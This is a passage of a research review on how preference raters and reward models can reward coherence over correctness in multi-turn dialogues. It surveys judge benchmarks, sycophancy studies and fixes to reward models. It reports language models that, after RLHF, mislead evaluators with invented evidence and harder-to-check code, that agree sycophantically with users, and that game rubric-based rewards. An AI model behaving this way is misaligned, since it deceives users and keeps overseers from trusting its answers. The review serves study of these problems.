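The best evaluator, Qwen-Plus, chose the better trajectory 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues also read the judges' mistakes and found several recurring patterns, but did not report how often each occurred, so the patterns are best read as examples of what can go wrong.

In a pattern called "compliance inertia", a judge overlooks a safety violation at the end of a trajectory because many helpful and harmless turns came before it. If earlier good behaviour does make judges more lenient, they might also excuse a false claim at the end of an otherwise sound conversation. But the evidence that the earlier turns cause this leniency is weak, because the violation came late in a long text, where a judge might have missed it anyway. The worse trajectories in the safety tasks also averaged 2,233 tokens, compared with 1,219 for the better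 ones, so a simple preference for length could have produced the same mistakes. To isolate the effect of the earlier turns, researchers would have to place the same violation after disjointed turns of equal length.

Another pattern is closer to the choice between dialogues A and B. When a user changed a request midway, weaker judges often rated the agent that successfully carried out the original plan above the one that followed the new instruction, rewarding continuity when a change of course was right. Wang and colleagues also found that judges sometimes rewarded unnecessary tool use over a direct answer. That resembles rating a dialogue higher because it seems to deepen, although using a tool can at least turn up new evidence.

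Average judging accuracy rose from 58.5% for conversations of up to five turns to 68.3% for those of 16 to 20 turns, then fell to 57.5% for those longer than 30. The kinds of task varied with length, so these figures don't show the effect of length alone. In the longest group, automated judges were right 65.8% of the time, while reward models that give a single score were right 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance.

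### One hidden flaw in a conversation

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more precisely whether a judge can identify why one conversation is better than another. It uses generated pairs of conversations about documents on machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair is meant to be sound, and the other has a single flaw in one of the assistant's turns. A judge earns credit only if it names the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, so choosing the right conversation by luck or for the wrong reason is not enough.

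There were seven types of flaw:

- contradicting an earlier correct claim
- avoiding the central question
- burying the answer in a disorganised reply
- inventing an answer that the document doesn't support
- forgetting an instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing to answer when the document contains the answer

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after these checks and later filtering, which removed pairs that all the judges agreed on and those most likely to be mislabeled.

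Tang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to rate 21 judges and all the conversation pairs on one scale, as if each judge were playing a match against each pair. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The judges ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Unsupported answers were among the easiest flaws to catch, with a median rating of 849, and failing to ask for clarification was the hardest, at 1525. These ratings imply the following chances that a judge earns credit on a pair of median difficulty.

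| Judge | Unsupported answer | Failure to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1959) | 99.8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (1510) | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (762) | 38% | 1% |

Newer models have replaced these judges since May 2026, but the difference between the two flaws is still informative. Tang and colleagues explain that a judge can check an invented answer against the source document. A rater of dialogue A has no such document. The assistant's first mistake in that dialogue, answering confidently without asking for the missing figures, also resembles the hardest flaw. But some of the difficulty may come from the labels. When Tang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 11 of the 17 pairs they removed as unclear or mislabelled involved this flaw.

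Judges also seemed to favour conversations from their own model. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh place to third as a judge when it replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, while GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. As with the reward models in *RewardBench 2*, the source of a text mattered as well as its quality.

The rating format also made a difference. In a test with 100 pairs, the judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over four points higher than the flawed ones, but the gap was less than one point for the three weakest judges. The judges' ranking was similar to their ranking in direct comparisons, but not the same (a correlation of 0.81).

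RankJudge's disorganised replies come closest to testing coherence while holding the facts fixed. In one pair, both assistants correct the same three misunderstandings about a research paper, but one starts with a minor technical detail and reaches the main point halfway through. This kind of flaw was nearly as hard for judges to identify as a failure to ask for clarification. But RankJudge has no matching pair in which the clearer reply is false, so it doesn't test whether judges would accept a false answer because it was well organised.

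It also has no pair like dialogues A and B. Tang and colleagues left out factual error as a separate type of flaw, reasoning that more specific types cover the forms it takes over several turns. Self-contradiction, for example, covers an assistant that states a fact in its second turn and denies it in its fifth, but not one that states a falsehood and then repeats it. The checks also reject any pair in which the document fails to support a claim outside the flawed turn, so no assistant has an earlier mistake to correct.

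In every pair with a contradiction, the earlier claim is meant to be right and the later one wrong. A judge could therefore find the flawed turn by always choosing the later of two conflicting claims. In dialogue B, the same rule would flag the correction as the flawed turn.

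## What language models do after training on these judgements

If a reward model gives coherence too much weight, a language model trained to score well on it may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In the best test of this, people checked answers a model gave before and after RLHF, but the test used single answers rather than dialogues. There is good evidence that models persist in early mistakes in multi-turn dialogues, but little evidence on whether training on human judgements causes this.

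### More approval, but hardly more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The proxy reward is the automatic score used in training in place of the human reward. Training can raise the proxy reward without making answers more correct, and Wen and colleagues investigated whether it would also mislead people into judging wrong answers correct.

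The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its automatic tests (34 on average). Both models had 7 billion parameters.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models as proxies, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two responses. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

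The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The false positive rate in the table covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
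|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the first, readers did worse than random guessing.

The evaluators were still making an effort. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the proxy reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

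Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which readers noticed. After RLHF, it argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Both versions invented evidence, but the later version's inventions were more convincing. It once made up statistics about open-access publishing, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree.

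The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's wrong program passed 58.3%.

The arguments became more consistent, as one would expect if training removed a clue that readers rely on. But Wen and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so their study cannot show how much consistency contributed compared with invented evidence.

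### What the models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the experiment and found that neither reward model for the reading task saw the passage during RLHF. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not check a quotation or a fact.

The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–89% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Training under these conditions can still teach a model to write arguments that score well, even though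 it cannot make the model's answers much more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. In a further run, they withheld the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The lack of text therefore explains most of the original model's failure to improve, while the slight decline must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

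The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

In a reply printed with an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also say that training software commonly cuts long inputs short and that they never explicitly rewarded deception. Their critics object that they mentioned neither choice in the original paper, although they presented their method as standard RLHF.

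The measurements on people are still valid, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and its readers did have the passage. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It supports the narrower claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the judge cannot see the facts. A rater of dialogue A who doesn't know the figures missing from it is in much the same position as that reward model.

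The repaired experiment also leaves open how convincing the remaining mistakes were. Suppose the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, as it did there, while the share of them that readers accept rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Before training, readers would accept wrong answers to

0.51 × 46.7% ≈ 24%

of all questions, and afterwards to

0.28 × 70.2% ≈ 20%

Readers would be misled slightly less often overall, even though each mistake would be much harder to catch.

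### Coherence with the user's view

A sycophantic model seeks approval in unwanted ways, often by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Such agreement is a kind of coherence, because the response fits what the user has said whether or not it fits the facts.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, all now old. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the real poet when asked directly. In another test, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

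To find out whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, and a regression to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

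"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

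Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat their mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model became more likely to repeat that mistake and to slant its feedback towards the user's taste. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should have removed it if the reward model strongly disfavoured sycophancy.

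A later study from Meta weakens the case against human raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. They used three datasets of human preferences and had a language model judge whether the user's claims were correct and grade how much each response agreed with those claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

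| Claims by the user | Anthropic's crowdworker data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the first two collections, raters clearly favoured agreement with valid factual claims, as a developer would want. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points from Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions. Raters in Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. The raters' role and instructions may therefore matter a good deal.

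Even when raters judge well, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward agreement in general. This could happen if most of the claims users make in the training data are valid and the model cannot check them. A reward model can likewise learn to reward coherence from raters who reward only correctness.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how the text before a question affects a model. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost seven percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, but a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models became more agreeable in response to signs of a person with views and a history, not to longer input alone.

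### Giving way and staying put

A sycophantic model will contradict itself when a user objects to a right answer, and will repeat a wrong answer that the user has accepted, as in dialogue A. Studies of multi-turn dialogues find both models that give in too easily and models that stick to their position too long.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations to study whether models give way to users. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. In each later turn, the user proposed another wrong answer and asked whether the model wanted to keep its answer or switch. In a second test, the model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above", which was correct. The user then proposed either the right answer, which the model should accept,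 or another wrong one, which it should reject. The table gives results for one of the three sets of questions, based on the American medical licensing exam.

| Model | Right with all options shown at once | Still right after seeing them one by one | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
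| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% | 65.7% | 36.3% |

Guo and colleagues describe "blind switching", in which a model accepts right and wrong suggestions about equally often. On these questions, three Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models fit this pattern. The other 12 accepted right suggestions at least ten points more often than wrong ones. The three Qwen models' final scores were about 6% here, over four turns, and about 13% on the other two sets, over three turns. Tossing a coin at each turn would produce similar scores, so these models may have failed to handle the format rather than yielded to the user.

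The models kept "none of the above" in 25.0% of cases on average, even less often than they kept a right answer. Guo and colleagues present this as a much steeper fall, but their published starting figures for the two tests are identical for all 17 models, so the size of the fall is doubtful.

More recent models can also give way quickly. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a patient disputed a diagnosis over three turns without adding any clinical information. When Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis, it did so at the first objection 70.5% of the time. The share was at least 70% for all but one of the other models, so later objections usually changed fewer diagnoses than the first.

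Models more often stick to an earlier answer when the user doesn't object to it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* splits one problem over several turns, starting with the user asking how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that the boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before the last message will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

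Models often stuck to such early answers. Their best performances were only slightly worse than when they received the whole problem at once, but the gap between their best and worst performances grew sharply. The models could evidently solve the problems, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation had started. The effect appeared even in two-turn conversations.

### Did raters teach this, or does it come from the model's own text?

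Models might persist in errors even if raters had never rewarded them for doing so. A language model first learns to predict ordinary text, in which later sentences usually agree with earlier ones, so it may also give later answers that agree with its earlier ones, including the wrong ones.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for this explanation in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. They removed models' earlier replies from the conversation and kept only the user's messages. This partly restored accuracy on mathematics problems split up using Laban and colleagues' method. The user's messages were still spread over several turns, so the models' own replies must have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

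They also looked for such damage in 150 real conversations, using GPT-5.2 to write the replies and another model to check them. In 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), something from an earlier reply had wrongly carried over. For example, one user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting that only made sense for the old method. Most often, the model continued with its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. In 27 turns, it repeated a false claim.

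When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, the errors disappeared from all 96 of the flagged turns they retested. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, rather than the length of the conversation. That is probably right, but the test was easy to pass, since a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in its context. Some flags might also have disappeared if the researchers had regenerated the replies with the original history.

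These results show that a model's own text can mislead it, but GPT-5.2 had already been trained on preferences or similar rewards, which could have made it rely more or less on its earlier answers. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) argues for more reliance. The researchers planted a preference in the text that three models worked from, and all three still followed it 20 turns later in every run. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, but did not test the models before that training. Guo and colleagues also suspect that RLHF caused the losses in their conversations, but they tested only instruction-tuned models.

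Another possibility is that models have had too little training on long conversations. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request made on its own. An automated judge preferred the end-of-conversation reply 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, where 50% would mean no difference.

Graf and colleagues then trained Olmo 3, an open model whose training data consists mostly of single exchanges. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations raised its score from 30.1% to 42.9%. Preference training on single exchanges alone also raised it, from 30.1% to 35.0%. So in this case, training on preferences did not widen the gap between short and long conversations. But in the added multi-turn data, a stronger model had supplied the preferred answers and a weaker model the rejected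 ones. The requests also did not depend on earlier turns, so the test had no early mistake for the model to correct.

There is some direct evidence that judges prefer continuity, though it comes from automated judges comparing single answers. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compared pairs of correct answers in which only one went back on an earlier step. The judges preferred the answer without backtracking, even when the comparison used the shortest answer of each kind. On one benchmark, a judge that reasons before deciding chose the answer without backtracking 74–78% of the time and the one with backtracking 19%. Since both answers were correct, these judges were penalising visible correction itself. A model trained on their choices could learn to hide its corrections or stop making them. Human raters might judge differently, especially when a correction changes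 advice they were about to follow.

The closest thing to a comparison before and after RLHF suggests the opposite, at least for sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give more consistent answers. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% in the base version, which had learned only to predict text, and fell by 0.2% in the instruction-tuned version. The researchers conclude that RLHF protects against this effect. However, they measured how each version responded to further training, not whether it would correct its own mistakes in a conversation.

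### A comparison that could decide between the explanations

An experimenter would need four versions of the same model: the base version, one fine-tuned on example conversations, and two copies of the fine-tuned version trained further with RLHF. One copy would learn from raters' ordinary preferences and the other from labels based on checked answers, with the same prompts and amount of training.

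Every version would continue the same prewritten conversations. In some, the assistant has already given a wrong answer, as in dialogue A, and in others it has not yet answered. The user's messages would stay neutral, because an objection or a sign of approval would bring in sycophancy. The experimenter would use only questions that all versions usually get right when asked afresh, and would measure

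persistence = P(wrong now, given a wrong earlier answer) − P(wrong now, given no earlier answer)

Prewritten replies ensure that no version starts with more mistakes than another. Models may treat these replies as their own. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for unrelated text that the researchers had substituted for its replies.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
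| Persistence is high in the base version and stays the same | The model relies on its own text, whatever raters prefer |
| It rises with fine-tuning on examples | The example conversations contain too few corrections |
| It rises only with raters' preferences | Raters reward continuity |
| It rises with both kinds of label | Something else about RLHF causes it |
| It falls only with checked labels | The tendency was there already, and raters fail to remove it |

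The last result would mean that both explanations are partly right. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was present at the start of reinforcement learning and that the reward model did not eliminate it.

The comparison between the fine-tuned version and its two copies matters most, because a base model handles dialogue poorly and may treat the conversation as a document to complete. The experiment should also include conversations in which the earlier answer was right, because a model that always reversed itself would show no persistence but would be no better at telling which of its answers needed correcting.

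## Ways to keep coherence from standing in for correctness

When an assistant strays from the topic or loses track of what it has said, the dialogue is harder to follow and use, even if every claim in it is true. A countermeasure should therefore let raters give credit for coherence but stop them from treating it as evidence of correctness.

The disease example can test this if we add a third dialogue to A and B, in which the assistant says 9% from the start and stays coherent. A good training signal would rank this dialogue first, B second and A last. Ordinary raters may rank A above B, but a signal that ignored coherence would give no reason to prefer the third dialogue's answer to B's final answer.

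### Changing the rating task

Elangovan and colleagues say the halo effect leads raters to mistake fluency for truth, and they recommend splitting an answer into single facts before checking it. For a dialogue, one person could list the claims and another could rate the style. A third could check the claims against outside sources without seeing the conversation, so that how well the turns fit together could not sway their judgment.

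No published study appears to have measured how much more accurate this would make raters. The nearest evidence is about how consistently people rate single texts. *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) found that when people judged summaries of scientific papers part by part, the interquartile range of their scores (the spread of the middle half) fell from 0.40 to 0.26, while the order of the systems stayed the same. The narrower range doesn't show that the scores were more accurate, because raters who agree more closely can still share a bias.

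Splitting a long dialogue into separate claims can also give too little weight to an important error. Dialogue A's account of how doctors stage the disease and its comparison of side effects could both be entirely true. A rater who counted true claims might then give A a high mark, although its advice depends on a false figure.

A better yes-or-no question for each turn would be whether the answer still relies on a false claim. All three of A's answers would fail, while B's first two would fail and its third would pass, so B would get credit for the correction. But labelling behaviours turn by turn is slow, and with ABC-Eval it took more than five times as long as ordinary ratings.

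Tools can make checking faster, but their design matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checked facts in AI outputs more accurately with an AI assistant. Showing the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to over-rely on it, while showing only search results and evidence produced more appropriate trust. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence gave the best results.

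*CANDY* (2025) reports accuracy on single claims taken from Chinese misinformation. For claims from after 2023, a language model alone was right 71% of the time. Four groups of people with different levels of education were right 72–82% of the time with web search, 74–83% with a language model and 77–87% with both. *CANDY* describes the language model as consistently more helpful than search, but search was slightly ahead in two of the eight published comparisons. Having both was best in all eight.

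Raters assisted by an AI model may copy its judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that, in a subjective labelling task, the overlap between annotators' labels and GPT-4's rose by 40% or more when annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions. A rater who copies the assisting model would repeat any mistake it shares with the model that wrote the dialogue.

Some developers already give raters tools for checking responses. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference data for reward models, could use search engines and leading language models. When an annotator could not tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair. This removes noise but may also remove the difficult cases from which a reward model could learn most about correctness.

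Automated judges benefit from tools too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) added a fact-checking agent to several judges that compared single long answers. Every judge then agreed with the known right choice more often than before, and more often than human annotators did. However, changing GPT-4o's prompt and the way its verdict was read raised its agreement from 63% to 78% without any fact-checking, so some of the gain may not require a tool.

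### Keeping a record of the claims

A rater of a long dialogue has to remember what the assistant said many turns ago. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, hand this job to software that stores claims in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. Unlike most of the research on countermeasures, theirs tests multi-turn dialogues. The software processes each answer as follows:

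1. A language model rewrites the answer as triples, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). It labels each one, for example as a statement or as advice.
2. The software adds the triples to the graph and merges names with nearly the same meaning.
3. It compares each new claim with earlier claims about the same thing. Separate detectors look for negations, opposites, changed numbers and incompatible values. Each detector that fires has a confidence, such as 0.95 for a negation and 0.92 for a changed number.
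4. The logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence. The software combines it with a score for relevance to the question and one for connection to earlier turns, usually with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
5. If the logic score is below 0.6, the whole turn can score at most 0.40, where 0.60 is a pass.

The dialogue's score is an average that gives later turns more weight, adjusted up or down according to whether the turns are improving.

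In one of Shil and Samui's examples, the assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The negation detector fires, so the logic score is 0.05. The fourth answer is relevant and well connected, and would otherwise score

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.62

but the cap reduces this to 0.40. The software also reports the two conflicting claims, so a person can see the reason for the low score.

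On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, SKG-Eval's scores for whole dialogues had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o reading the full history. SKG-Eval cost $0.71 per 1,000 turns, and GPT-4o cost $27.10.

Other results are less convincing. SKG-Eval scored 79.8 to GPT-4o's 60.4 on F1, which combines finding contradictions with avoiding false alarms, but Shil and Samui wrote the six test conversations to match their own detectors. They also report that SKG-Eval ranked six models exactly as people did, while an automated judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's. The judge's published scores give a correlation of about 0.33, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

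The detectors can also penalise a harmless change of topic. In the breakfast example, a remark that carbohydrates are the body's preferred fuel gets a logic score of 0.55. Shil and Samui say this turn passes, but their rule would cap its score at 0.40.

SKG-Eval checks whether claims agree with one another, not whether they are true. Under its published rules, dialogue A should get full marks for logic because it never changes its figure, while dialogue B's correction should trigger the changed-number detector and fail. The software excuses some revisions, but only when the user asks for them, so it presumably would not excuse an assistant's unprompted correction. Agreement with human ratings does not show that SKG-Eval avoids this problem, since those ratings may reward coherence too.

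The record could still be useful if a contradiction triggered a check instead of a penalty. A fact-checker could look up both of B's figures, find that the second is right and give credit for the correction. To catch A, the checker would also have to examine claims that many later answers depend on, even when nothing contradicts them. Shil and Samui list fact-checking against outside sources as future work.

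### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also leave the labels alone and adjust the reward model trained on them. The three methods below were all tested on single answers or solutions, and none targeted coherence.

#### Editing the final weights

A typical reward model ends by multiplying a long list of internal numbers by a list of weights, w, and adding up the results. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only these weights. They look for patterns in the internal numbers that correspond to seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Natural differences between answers help to identify each pattern, as do rewrites that, for example, lengthen or shorten an answer. If c is the direction in which the internal numbers change with an attribute, the edited weights are

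w − λ × (w·c / c·c) × c

The fraction measures how much the reward depends on that direction. Setting λ to 1 removes this dependence, and a smaller value removes part of it. Liu and colleagues choose λ so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, the method then selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without using preference labels from that dataset.

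After editing, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, two tests in which style and quality conflict. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. That test included only single-turn pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would have scored 100%, while the edited models did about as well as random guessing.

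Training language models with an edited reward gave more direct evidence. Answers from a small Qwen model grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. An automated judge rated the answers trained with the edited reward slightly higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). With a Llama model, the edited reward produced answers of the same quality that were less wordy and less sycophantic.

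Adding coherence as an eighth attribute would require rewrites that change how well the turns fit together but keep the claims the same. If raters overvalue coherence, reducing its weight makes the reward model agree with them less, so the procedure might reach its limit on lost accuracy and stop before it had corrected the bias.

#### Averaging over a misleading feature

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, worked on process reward models for mathematics. In one example, a step concluded that x was both at least 5 and at most −5, and still scored 0.973 out of 1. They looked for internal features that were more active in such wrong but high-scoring steps than in other steps. They then rescored each step with the feature set to each of its possible values and averaged the results:

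adjusted score = Σ (score if the feature had value z) × (how often z occurs)

Suppose a step would score 0.9 with the feature and 0.5 without it, and 30% of all steps have it. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, whether or not this step has the feature.

Using the adjusted scores to choose between solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. These gains are modest, but the method did not require retraining. It lowered the scores of wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average, and someone first had to identify those steps. It probably would not reduce the effect of coherence on the reward, because Song and colleagues treat coherent, logical reasoning as something the reward should depend on.

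#### Rubrics with fixed signs

A rubric-based reward scores an answer on many separate criteria and adds up the weighted scores. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored the answers on each criterion and also ranked them according to the constitution. The researchers fitted the weights to these rankings.

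Because each criterion has its own weight, a developer can see what the reward favours. For one of the three models, Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. Penalising it made all three trained models less likely to change their rating of a text when the user said they liked or disliked the text. The improvement also held for arguments, a kind of text that was not in the training data.

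In another version, Gaebler and colleagues fixed the signs of the weights in advance, so that desirable qualities could never lower the reward and undesirable ones could never raise it. The results were similar. Fixing the sign doesn't prevent coherence from counting too much, however, because coherence is desirable and its weight can be positive, as it should be, and still be too large.

In the earlier example, correctness was worth 1 point and coherence ran from 0 to 3, so a wrong dialogue could make up for its error with up to three points of coherence. Limiting coherence's weight to less than one third would prevent this. With a weight of 0.3, the three dialogues score

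Right from the start: 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9

B: 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3

A: 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

which is the desired order. Coherence still decides between equally correct dialogues. The limit only works if the correctness score is itself reliable, though, so the rubric cannot replace outside checks.

Gaebler and colleagues' method for detecting sycophancy could also be adapted to dialogues. Their grader compares an answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. A developer could regenerate A's third answer without the assistant's earlier turns. If the 90% figure disappeared, the model was probably repeating it to stay consistent. This test would miss mistakes that the model makes even without seeing its earlier turns.

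Rubrics also have risks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions. Strong judges using the rubric preferred it to the untrained version on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. A model can meet every rubric criterion while becoming less precise, relevant or concise, a problem similar to apparent deepening.

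*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score through the bias alone. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, a constant bias in the training judge cannot explain the difference. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout counters the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

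### Why removing one cue can strengthen another

One way to correct a bias towards coherence is to subtract coherence from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains how this kind of correction can fail even when it passes every test of the reward model. Misleading cues often occur together, so when one no longer raises the reward, training can shift to another.

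Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness, 0.8 for each point of coherence and 0.6 for each point of confident wording, with the last two running from 0 to 3. The language model can write three kinds of dialogue:

| Dialogue | Correctness | Coherence | Confidence | Original reward | Reward without coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, coherent | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| B: corrects itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
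| Wrong, disjointed, very confident | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The original reward favours A. Removing coherence from it gives the highest reward to the third dialogue, which is as wrong as A and harder to follow. A developer who tests the change only on pairs like A and B will see B score higher than A and conclude that the correction works.

The outcome depends on what the language model tends to write. In standard RLHF, which penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, the best possible result of training is

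new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

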